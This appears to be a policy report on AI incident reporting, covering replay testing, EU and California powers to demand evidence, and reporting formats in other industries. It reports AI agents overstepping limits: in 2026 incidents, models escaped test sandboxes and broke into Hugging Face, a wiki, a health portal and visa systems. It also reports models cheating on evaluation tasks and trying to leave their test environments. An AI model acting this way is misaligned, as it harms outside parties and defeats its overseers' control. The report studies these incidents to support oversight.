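The records often no longer exist. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers of the most advanced models must preserve, and it calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever is running it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows why tracing matters. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. If Hugging Face had filed a report during those days, it could not have named the developer, and an analyst could not have filed the report under a model.

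American federal guidance asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what an agent did and find the root cause before restarting it, but the guidance is voluntary. Hoefer points out that the most useful reports are also the most dangerous to the companies that write them, because a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to show what the company knew and when. GovAI suggests testing safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. The EU's code of practice makes a smaller concession. Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the code recognises that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

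### Running the failure again

Drug regulators can rarely repeat the event they are investigating. If a patient's liver fails after she takes a new medicine, investigators cannot ethically give it to her again to see what happens. Instead, they study other patients, who differ in age, illness and the other drugs they take, and this can take years.

An analyst of AI failures can put the same question to the same model a thousand times in an afternoon, as long as somebody kept the model version and the context. She can also change one thing at a time. For example, if logs survive for 15 of the 24 dosage complaints about the eight medical chatbots, she can replay those conversations with the suspect version of the unit-reading library, then with the previous version, keeping everything else the same. If 14 of the 15 give the wrong dose with the suspect version and none does with the previous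 one, the suspect version caused those 14 errors.

Most failures of language models are less regular, because the same input can produce different outputs. If a failure occurs in a share p of replays, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replays is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a failure occurs in 2% of replays, 150 replays give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it doesn't appear in any of the 150, the true rate is probably below 2% but may not be zero. With millions of users, a failure in 1% of such conversations could still produce a steady flow of complaints.

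Starting from conversations that went wrong helps her. To find a failure that affects one session in 10,000 with the same confidence, she would need to check about 30,000 randomly chosen sessions, but the failure may recur in a tenth of replays of a session that already failed.

A replay also needs a comparison. Suppose an agent leaks data in 30 of 200 runs after reading a certain web page, and in none of 200 runs without the page. If the page had no effect, the chance of all 30 leaks falling in the first group would be less than one in a billion. The analyst can then give the same page to agents from the other seven developers. If four of them also leak data, she has shown a pattern across models without relying on anyone's categories, and can look for what the affected agents share.

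An analyst may be unable to replay the failure if the developer has retired the model version or the web page has changed. Agents also act on files, accounts and other programs, so an exact replay requires copies of those too. If the original input is lost, the analyst can write a similar one, but reproducing the failure with it would show only that the failure is possible, not that it caused the complaints. Replaying an attack on someone else's computer also requires an isolated test environment, and in 2026 several such environments were less isolated than their operators believed.

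### Whom to warn, and when

A warning about a faulty library can go to everyone at once because it gives attackers little help, but developers should hear about a jailbreak before the public does, because publishing its text lets anyone use it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that governments should have the authority to pass such information to vulnerable companies.

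The warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, then waited a month before writing to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

Warnings also change the data, because developers that hear about a failure search their logs for it. The analyst should record the date of each warning and count later reports by the date of the event.

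### Powers to demand evidence

A regulator that relies on voluntary cooperation will get most of its information from the companies most willing to share it. The AI Act contains three powers of different scope that could help with an investigation.

| Provision | Products covered | What the authority can obtain | Main limit for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 74 | High-risk systems | Documentation, training and test data; source code as a last resort | The rules on which systems are high-risk start in December 2027 |
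| Article 91 | General-purpose models | Documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance | Reaches the model's developer, not the companies that build on the model |
| Article 92 | General-purpose models | Access to the model, to evaluate it | Requires inadequate answers under Article 91 or an investigation of systemic risk in the legal sense |
| California, SB 53 | The most advanced models | The date of the incident, a short description and why it qualifies | No power for the receiving office to demand logs or test the model |

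Article 92 is the most valuable of these powers for checking a suspected failure, because it would let the AI Office reproduce the failure itself. Article 91 is quicker and lets the Commission request information from the developer. The Commission must give its legal basis, its purpose, the information it wants and a deadline, and may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, as the European Commission's *Article 91* explains. Developers that refuse or give false answers risk a fine.

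Neither power would help much with the eight medical chatbots, whose makers do not develop general-purpose models. National authorities would have to rely on Article 74 and on a separate right to see high-risk systems' logs, which developers must keep for at least six months. But the articles on logs have been postponed, and the Act sets no minimum period for keeping general-purpose models' logs.

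Hennis points out that the Act never mentions near misses, but the code of practice mentions them three times and requires developers to consider them when identifying risks and updating their safety documents. Developers that signed the code should therefore have records of near misses. The AI Office could probably request these records under Article 91, even though near misses fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident.

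California has much less to work with. Arnold and Llerena say existing state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, and argue that authorities will need investigative powers because they can't know in advance which details will matter. The state's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mission Local. Such an investigation can uncover documents, but it is meant to establish whether one company broke the law, not to compare several companies' models.

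### Warnings between developers

Developers can sometimes check a suspicion faster than any regulator because they have the logs and the models. Their main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members signed the agreement on sharing warnings in March 2025.

Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and used them to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous purposes. A shared collection of jailbreaks is close to what an analyst would want, since each member can run the whole collection on its own models. But the update doesn't include the number of warnings, the delay between discovery and warning, or an example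 of a failure that a member fixed as a result. The exchange is confidential, so neither regulators nor small developers outside the group see the material. The forum plans to include other companies and build channels to governments.

In the best-documented case from 2026, a public warning led another company to check for similar failures. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then began searching its own security tests for similar behaviour, and on 30 July announced that it had found three incidents. OpenAI may also have warned Anthropic privately, but Anthropic describes the search as a response to the incident OpenAI had disclosed.

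Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it around the end of 2026, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If the body agreed on a log format, it could make shared failures much easier to check, though regulators would still need a right to see the logs.

### How authorities learned of the 2026 incidents

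Hugging Face went public first, announcing on 16 July that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. It did not yet know whose agent it was. According to a report carried by Euronext, EU officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission privately before announcing their incidents. KQED reported that OpenAI also told Bloomberg it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities.

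California received no mandatory report. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, so the only reporting trigger that could apply was the one for a model deceiving its developer. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion as covering only tests designed to provoke deception, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking ability. They think the harder condition to meet was that the event show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. On either reading, the state had to learn the details from what OpenAI and its invited investigators published. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

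Other incidents came out in less orderly ways. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a serious-incident report, but did not disclose when the report had arrived or which article it came under. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. In October, Anthropic itself told the US government about the visa applications.

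The accounts took different forms. OpenAI published a technical report and gave access to investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had responded. Anthropic wrote its own assessment of four incidents and gave transcripts to METR. It found the fourth incident, which dated from January, only while collecting those transcripts.

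GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which EU rules do not currently require. It also recommends that developers plan fixes for each failure, that authorities check whether developers carry out those plans, and that the lessons reach the whole industry.

### What the Commission has asked for

The Commission first used its new enforcement powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It later sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models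 are used, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting.

The Commission asked further questions in November. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

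By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter quoted by Bloomberg. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

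Whether the Act applies is disputed. It exempts research, and its Article 55 duties begin when a developer places a model on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not a pre-release model, also took part. Bloomberg's sources suggested the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

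The November questions are a good start for finding shared failures because two companies have to answer the same ones. The companies' incident counts will be comparable only if both use the same definition of an incident and say how widely they searched. The questions, as publicly described, also don't cover transcripts or access to the models, which the AI Office would need to test for a common cause.

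### Whether the incidents share a cause

The incidents cluster by disclosure date, but most of the cluster disappears when they are sorted by event date. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, all disclosed one or more between 21 July and 4 August. The first disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and the four incidents it eventually found had happened between January and July. An analyst who counted by disclosure date might conclude that something had changed in every model that summer.

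The circumstances do overlap, as the public accounts show.

| Incident | The model's task | How it could reach outside systems | Safeguards against hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Security test | It exploited an unknown flaw in an internal service | Off |
| Anthropic's three July disclosures | Security test | A supplier had misconfigured the test environment | Off |
| UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 | Security test | The testers gave it internet access | Off |
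| Anthropic and the visa forms | Filling in a practice form | The practice form failed to load, and it found the real one | Not stated |

OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the July disclosures to misconfigured test environments. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they then entered outsiders' computers. The UK institute's case separates the two questions because, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, yet it still took unauthorised actions.

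At least three explanations fit these facts. Developers may train models in similar ways that reward finishing a task by almost any means. Testers may be creating the problem by switching off safeguards and setting hacking tasks. Or the incidents may have separate causes and look alike because everyone searched for the same thing. The visa forms are weak evidence against the second explanation, since that model had an ordinary clerical task but is only one case. A common supplier could also explain some of the incidents. Anthropic's July cases all involved the testing company Irregular, so an analyst should check whether Irregular also built the environment in which Gemini broke out.

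The public accounts therefore show similar behaviour in similar circumstances, but they don't establish a common cause. Arnold and Llerena list questions that would help to identify one, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions and incentives the models had, how their safeguards differed from those of released models, and how hard it was to stop them. If both developers answered these questions in the same format, an analyst could at least see which conditions were present in every case.

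Rerunning the test under controlled conditions would be better still. Testers could give models from both companies the same task in the same sealed environment. They could then vary whether safeguards are on and whether the model can finish the task within the rules, changing one condition at a time. If both models crossed the boundary only with safeguards off, the test conditions would be the likely cause. If they also crossed it with safeguards on whenever they got stuck, similar training would become the leading explanation.

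### Tests that need no developer reports

Outsiders can run some comparisons like this without help from a developer's reporting department. For example, Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that AI models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. A laboratory could measure such cheating by giving eight models the same 25 scenarios, and might find that one model cheats in 1% of runs and another in 60%.

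Regulators could not calculate such figures from incident reports. The laboratory knows how many times it ran each model, a count that the reports lack, and it applies one definition of cheating to all the models. It can also detect a weakness that every model has had since release, which would never cause a rise in reports.

An analyst can't identify a shared failure from the overall rates alone, just as two 10% failure rates did not show how often two models fail together. If each scenario had the same number of runs, a model that cheated in 8% of runs might have cheated every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23, or occasionally in all 25. Two models that always cheat in the same two scenarios probably have something in common, but an analyst would need the results for each scenario to see this.

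Government institutes have run joint exercises in which testers from several countries give the same tasks to the same models. Comparing the results can show whether a difference comes from the model or the tester. An institute can also find failures that a developer has not reported. The British institute did this with Claude Mythos 5, though its own test caused the incident.

Such tests don't show how people actually use the models. A scenario includes a deployer's badly written instructions, a faulty library or a customer's unusual request only if the tester thought to add them. The failure rate also depends on how much pressure the scenario puts on the model. Anthropic found that its Opus 5.5 tried to leave the test environment in 1.5% of runs, but as Mills notes, these were adversarial experiments with tasks the model could not finish any other way. Nobody knows how often customers set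 such tasks.

A model's cheating rate also doesn't indicate how much harm it causes in total. If the test rates applied to real use, a model that cheats in 1% of 100 million runs would cheat a million times and generate more complaints than one that cheats in 60% of a million runs, which would cheat 600,000 times.

Reports can make the tests more realistic. An institute could take the conversations behind a signal, remove personal details, and run them on every major model each time a developer releases a new version. The 15 surviving dosage conversations would make a small but useful test, and the institute could learn that the bug had returned without any chatbot developer having to file anything.

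## What common reporting formats did in other industries

Testers can rerun a known failure on every major model, but they rely on reports to learn about failures nobody thought to test. In several industries, companies or countries that once designed their own reports now use a common form, and proposals for AI incident reporting often cite these industries as precedents. Common forms generally gave regulators more reports and made the reports easier to combine. The evidence that they revealed previously unknown shared failures is good for drugs but limited in other industries.

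### Drugs

Thalidomide, which doctors prescribed for morning sickness around 1960, caused limb deformities in babies. In response, the World Health Organization started a programme in 1968 to pool national authorities' reports of side effects. *WHODrug*, a history of the programme's drug dictionary, reports that the founding members were ten countries that had their own national reporting systems, and that 165 countries belonged by 2019. The pooled database, VigiBase, has grown to about 29 million reports, according to *Birth defects reporting and the use of dydrogesterone*.

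Pooling reports across countries helps regulators detect rare drug reactions. Suppose a reaction affects 1 in 10,000 users of a drug, and a country has 20,000 users. On average, two of them will have the reaction, and if people report 6% of cases, the national authority should expect 0.12 reports. About 25 such countries would have to pool their data to expect three reports, the minimum for a signal under Evans and colleagues' criteria.

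The programme standardised vocabulary long before it had a modern electronic format. Its drug dictionary links the brand names used in different countries to the same ingredients, and MedDRA now standardises the terms for reactions. Reports also share basic fields. *Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients* lists the country, the type of reporter, the patient's age and sex, the dates and outcome of the reaction, and whether the reporter suspects each drug of causing the reaction or only mentions that the patient was taking it.

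In 1997 ICH, a body that brings together drug regulators and manufacturers, agreed on E2B, a standard for exchanging reports of suspected drug reactions between computers. E2B has many fields, but a valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction.

*Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* explains that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which maintains VigiBase, regularly screens the whole database without a particular suspicion in mind. This screening produced the early signals about topiramate and antidepressants. The antidepressant signal is the closer parallel to a pattern across AI models, because several companies' products had the same effect on newborns. However, the standard search is for a simpler pattern, in which many countries report on one product, whereas an AI analyst wants to find one fault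 in many products.

The system needs a permanent centre, constantly revised dictionaries, and staff in each member country who check reports before passing them on. It still can't show in which country patients are safer. *Sensitivity of Quantitative Signal Detection in Regards to Pharmacological Neuroenhancement* points out that the mix of doctors, patients, companies and authorities who submit reports varies with each country's reporting system. The reports also don't show how many people took each drug.

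### Aviation

A 2003 directive required EU countries to collect reports of aviation incidents but let them decide much of the detail. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021), they adopted different rules and built separate databases. Some countries withheld data because they feared others would use it to rank them, and individuals feared repercussions for what they reported.

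Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, covers events that endanger an aircraft or a person, or could do so if not corrected, including near misses. National authorities send the reports to a central European repository using ECCAIRS, a shared software system with mandatory fields such as a headline, a file number and the date. Despite these fields, the data were still not uniform in 2022, when *ECCAIRS Coding Guidance*, by the data working group of the EU's network of aviation analysts, described the goal as "gradual harmonization" of quality between countries.

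The repository received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019, a bigger rise than the Commission forecast based on traffic and earlier trends. The Commission also estimated that reports were about 10% more complete than they would have been without the regulation, judging by how often people filled in the mandatory fields.

The EU later added a common way to rate risk, which EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* describes in two steps. An assessor first decides what kind of accident the event could most likely have become, how many people it could have killed, and how probable it was. The assessor then uses a matrix to turn severity and probability into a score. A near miss between two full airliners can therefore score high even though nobody was hurt.

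Under the EU's implementing rules, published on EUR-Lex, national authorities review the risk classifications and must ensure that those in the central repository follow the common scheme. The scheme therefore doesn't depend on every airline rating risk correctly. An AI regulator could likewise apply one severity scale to reports from developers that use different scales, if the reports describe what happened in enough detail.

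It is less clear what the pooled reports revealed. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, analyses them with national authorities and uses the results to set priorities for a European safety plan. The accident rate fell from 3.5 per million flights before the regulation to 1.3 afterwards, but it was already falling, and the European Commission drew no firm conclusion about the regulation's overall effect on accidents. A 2016 peak in recorded serious incidents came from changes in classification.

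Compliance cost the industry an estimated €15.3 million in 2018. National authorities spent about €7.7 million a year between them, and each needed about three more full-time staff. The Commission estimated benefits at 1.14 times costs, a thin margin given how few companies answered its cost questionnaire. Authorities complained that collecting and processing reports left little time to analyse them. An AI regulator with a few dozen safety staff could easily have the same problem.

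### Finance

EU banks and payment companies have reported major incidents since 2018 under an earlier payments law. In January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) introduced common templates across the financial sector. A firm sends a first notice within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. It sends a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report with the root cause within a month after that.

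The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) contains the first results. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025. They attributed 29% of these, or about 980, to failures at third parties, including technology suppliers, other financial firms and infrastructure operators. About 8% of all incidents affected more than ten countries.

Some of these 980 reports describe the same failure, because each affected firm must report its own losses and disruption. A single fault at a company that runs core systems for many small banks can produce dozens of reports. This repetition helps an analyst find shared failures if she can link the reports to the supplier.

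Shared failures showed up in the report totals. On 27 February 2025, a faulty storage component stopped the main European system for settling large payments for about ten hours, and the number of reports rose sharply that month. It rose sharply again after the April blackout in Spain and Portugal. But both events were public knowledge within hours, so these increases don't show that regulators can use the templates to find a hidden shared failure.

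DORA also requires firms to record their contracts with technology suppliers in a register. The European Supervisory Authorities intend to use the register alongside the incident reports, which could let them trace incidents at several firms to a common supplier. They designated 19 suppliers as critical between April and November 2025, according to Finance Magnates' *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings*. If 40 banks reported wrong balances over several weeks, an analyst could check how many used the same supplier and how many of that supplier's other customers had no trouble. She would need both numbers because many of the banks might use the same supplier simply because it is popular.

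The first year's data needed a lot of cleaning. Authorities excluded about 15% of the incidents because no final report had arrived by the February 2026 cut-off. Staff had to translate answers and correct country codes, and some firms had entered dates where the form asked for sums of money. One company applied the reporting criteria differently for so long that it inflated the total for its whole sector. From 2026, software will check the forms.

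Outside the EU, adopting a common reporting format is voluntary. The Financial Stability Board's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) defines 87 items of information that financial authorities can request, 39 of them optional. The board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, developed the format with industry over 18 months and published a machine-readable version. Even if no authority adopts it, a bank could use it to translate between the forms that different countries require.

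FIRE doesn't set common deadlines or define which incidents firms must report. Two countries could adopt all 87 items and still receive reports on very different incidents, for example if one requires a report after an hour's outage and the other only after a day's. The board plans a workshop in 2027 to find out how firms and authorities have used the format, so there are no results on detection yet.

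### Online platforms

The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to submit an entry to a public EU database for each content moderation decision, such as removing a post, and to publish periodic reports with totals. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) explains that the early reports were hard to compare or combine because their structure varied. The European Commission introduced common templates from July 2025 and adjusted the database to match.

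*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the first reports in the new format against 630 million database entries from eight platforms. One comparison covered actions that platforms took on their own initiative against content that broke their terms. In principle, the reports and the database should give the same count of these actions.

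| Platform | Database entries (millions) | Total in the platform's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

YouTube's report contains about 176 times as many actions as its database entries do. The comparison can't show which count is more accurate, or whether YouTube made an error or interpreted the two obligations differently.

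Some other mismatches come from undefined terms. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its entries as involving no automation, yet reported acting on the content the same day users created it. Trujillo and colleagues consider that combination implausible.

The templates require platforms to report the sensitivity of their automated detection, which the templates call recall. This figure would help an AI analyst correct developers' counts. Facebook reported 52% and X about 99%. YouTube reported 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements. Without a shared test set, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the detectors and how much from the way each company tested them. The platforms also had to break down the accuracy of their systems by language, but three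 broke it down by country instead and one gave no breakdown.

The common format made errors easier to find. Because the files were machine-readable, Trujillo and colleagues could check all eight platforms with software, which had not been possible before. They found failures of reporting, not failures shared by the platforms' moderation systems. Looking for shared failures would require the posts themselves, which the database leaves out. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) reports that platforms still followed different procedures after the change, and that researchers want more of the database's optional fields to become mandatory.

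### Automated vehicles

A common crash-report form has given the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, enough information to start investigations but not to compare companies. Before 2021, NHTSA received few timely crash notices, and they were inconsistent across manufacturers. It then ordered named companies to report certain crashes if an automated system had been running within 30 seconds of impact. The order covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake under a person's supervision.

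NHTSA adds a shared incident number that links all the reports of one crash, which solves a problem that AI reports also have. The linking is less reliable when a company leaves out or mistypes the vehicle's identification number.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) credits the reports on driver assistance with informing numerous investigations. It estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, or about ten full-time jobs. This is little work for an early warning system, partly because the order leaves a lot out. NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies.

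The crashes a company reports depend on what its cars can detect. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some cars transmit detailed data almost immediately after a crash, while the makers of other cars may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. Those makers will report fewer crashes even if their cars are no safer. A shared form doesn't correct for this difference, just as it doesn't correct for the two AI developers' unequal detectors.

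Even a connected car may not report a crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford had a programme for collecting data from its cars but had not designed it to send crash data. The company learned of one death from social media two weeks later, and of the other from the investigators a month later.

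Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far these drive, so crash rates can't be calculated from the reports alone. MITRE (2025) showed that this can be fixed by pooling mileage from several manufacturers to study driver-assistance systems. Some cars transmitted their mileage, while other figures came from dealer visits. Reporting practices varied, but the estimated safety effects agreed with those of earlier studies. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has asked NHTSA to require mileage in a standard form. MITRE's result suggests that even mileage collected in different ways would help.

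The reporting rule changed in June 2025. Companies no longer have to report some minor crashes, mainly those in which another vehicle struck a driverless car and the damage was $1,000 or less. Mengesha and colleagues found that the rate of reported crashes fell between 2024 and 2025. The narrower rule could explain part of that fall, unless they counted only crashes that both versions of the rule cover.

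### AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Some of these devices use AI, and MAUDE is the longest-running test of a common reporting form on AI products.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found only 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about the 823 AI devices it studied. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports (319 and 275 respectively). The paper says that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but its own table contradicts this, since the four largest product categories account for only 776, or 82%. Either way, most of the devices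 have few reports or none.

A lack of adverse event reports doesn't mean that a device works well. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for 5.2% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023 and recalls for 5.8%, so at least some devices must have been recalled without any adverse event on record. Nor does a high number of reports necessarily mean that a device is worse, because the makers of the two devices with the most reports may just be more diligent about reporting, as Babic and colleagues note.

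People did not always fill in the fields on the form. AI devices did worse than devices in general on all three of these.

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| When it happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The categories were unreliable too. Only two reports were classed as deaths, and in both the family had said the device was not involved. One injury followed a false negative from a heart scan, which the manufacturer traced to an analyst's mistake rather than its software. Broad codes also make the reports harder to interpret. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* used a public crosswalk to translate the FDA's problem codes into an international scheme. The scheme's top level has 27 categories, and one covers faults in both ordinary software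 and AI systems.

The most important gap is in what counts as an event. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells 100 patients they each have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 have it. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may be healthy. The error appears only when somebody compares all 100 predictions with the outcomes, and the form has no place for that comparison. If several companies' devices exaggerated risk in the same way, MAUDE might receive no reports of it.

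### Which conditions carry over to AI

Drug safety benefits from reports by doctors and patients, who notice harm that the manufacturer's own monitoring misses, as the crash investigators did with Ford. AI could have independent reporters too, especially hospitals, banks and other deployers that check a system's output in their normal work. Ordinary users are less dependable because they may not notice a failure.

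Outsiders also know little about causes. The maker of the glucose monitor told the FDA that it had too little information to investigate because one user had refused to help it troubleshoot. An AI developer, by contrast, can find the model version and the exact input without the user's help if the complaint includes a conversation number and the logs still exist.

Protection for people who file reports would be harder to copy. European aviation law bars employers from punishing people for what they report, except for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. Yet the European Commission found that 11 countries had failed to appoint a body to enforce this rule, and only 4 of 31 participants in an industry workshop knew of such a body in their country. Colleagues in a small organisation can often work out who filed an anonymous report. An engineer at an AI company who reports a fault in a project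 with five staff would face the same risk, even with a common reporting format.

Aviation also lets authorities use the reports only to improve safety, not to assign blame. This limit addresses the fear of ranking that once led countries to withhold data. AI developers have similar reasons to fear comparison. If a regulator promised to use near-miss reports only to look for shared faults, developers would probably submit more of them, but the regulator would need other evidence to judge individual companies.

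Finance has the most useful precedent for tracing a fault to its source, because DORA's register records which firms depend on which suppliers. AI has no equivalent, though recording the main base model, libraries and cloud services behind a product is technically feasible. Such a record could have led an analyst straight to the unit-reading library in the eight medical chatbots.

Of these conditions, AI falls furthest short on product stability. Frequent updates leave few reports for each version and make long delays much more harmful. A report about a model that changes weekly would arrive about four versions late if it took 31 days, X's median delay between a moderation decision and its database entry.

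## How much of the monitoring to prescribe

AI products change so often that a detailed monitoring rule can be out of date before companies have learned to follow it. Legislators therefore have to choose which parts of monitoring to prescribe and which to leave to developers. EU legislators have already made that choice twice for Article 72(3) of the AI Act, with different results.

### How a compulsory template became voluntary

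The original version of Article 72(3) gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to adopt a template for the monitoring plan and a list of the elements every plan had to include. The template was to be an implementing act, a set of binding rules that the Commission adopts after national governments have voted on it. *Article 72*, an online edition of the law, prints the old and new wording together.

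On 19 November 2025, about eleven weeks before the deadline, the European Commission proposed replacing the template with guidance. Its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), argued that the EU should harmonise such conditions only where strictly necessary, and that developers should be able to tailor monitoring to their own organisation. The guidance would not have to include a template.

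The amendment the European Union adopted in July 2026 is a compromise. The Commission must publish guidance, "including a template", by 2 September 2027, after considering the opinion of a board of national representatives. Companies won't have to use the template, because guidance can't bind them and the amendment removed the Commission's power to impose one. The template is described as voluntary only in recital 41, which is part of the preamble and helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties.

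Article 72(4), which the amendment left unchanged, lets makers of certain regulated products add the AI elements to their existing monitoring plans "using the template". A strict reading could require these companies to use the template, though recital 41 makes that reading unlikely.

The rest of the duty to monitor remains, including the requirement that developers of high-risk systems analyse, "where relevant", how their system interacts with other AI systems. This is the closest Article 72 comes to covering patterns across models, but two chatbots can share a fault without interacting. AI in machinery will follow separate rules, which the Commission must write into machinery law by August 2028, so monitoring of those products could use yet another format.

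The guidance is due only three months before the first high-risk rules start to apply. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, estimates in *AI omnibus* (2026) that companies typically need at least a year to work a newly published standard into their products and processes. If adopting a template takes even half as long, many developers will write their first plans without it.

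The Commission had little evidence about the effects of this change. It carried out no impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. It expected the AI amendments to save about €297 million to €433 million in total, but attributed none of that to dropping the template. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to national officials on 1 December, cites "stakeholder feedback" as the reason for the change. Several businesses had asked for flexibility, and at a meeting in September 2025 companies explained that monitoring varies greatly between sectors. But in a survey with 44 responses from companies preparing for the AI Act, 75% named unclear requirements and a lack of guidance as a challenge. A voluntary template addresses both complaints, which may explain why one remains.

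### A plan is not a report

The compulsory template would have given an analyst only limited help, because it would have standardised plans rather than results. One developer could have promised to count deletions per conversation and another per user. The analyst would have found both definitions under the same heading, but the figures would still not have been comparable.

Finding the definitions quickly is still useful. The Commission expected its AI Office to supervise at least 230 AI systems under the amended law. If each plan has its own layout and takes a day to read, one person would need about a year to read them all. With common headings, that person could compare every developer's sampling rate in a few days and see which developers don't sample at all. She would have to request the plans first, because developers keep them on file.

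So a legislator has to make separate decisions about how developers monitor and what they report. The five options below combine these decisions in different ways.

| Option | What an analyst can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free design | Compare each developer with its own past | She has to translate every definition herself |
| Guidance | Expect plans to cover similar topics | The regulator has to keep the guidance current |
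| Voluntary template | Compare the plans of developers that use it | The developers that don't may be the ones that matter |
| Compulsory common core beside a free plan | Combine and link reports from all developers | Developers fill in extra forms; the regulator maintains codes and tests |
| Fully prescribed plan | Compare failure rates between similar products | Some measurements don't suit the product, and every developer has the same blind spots |

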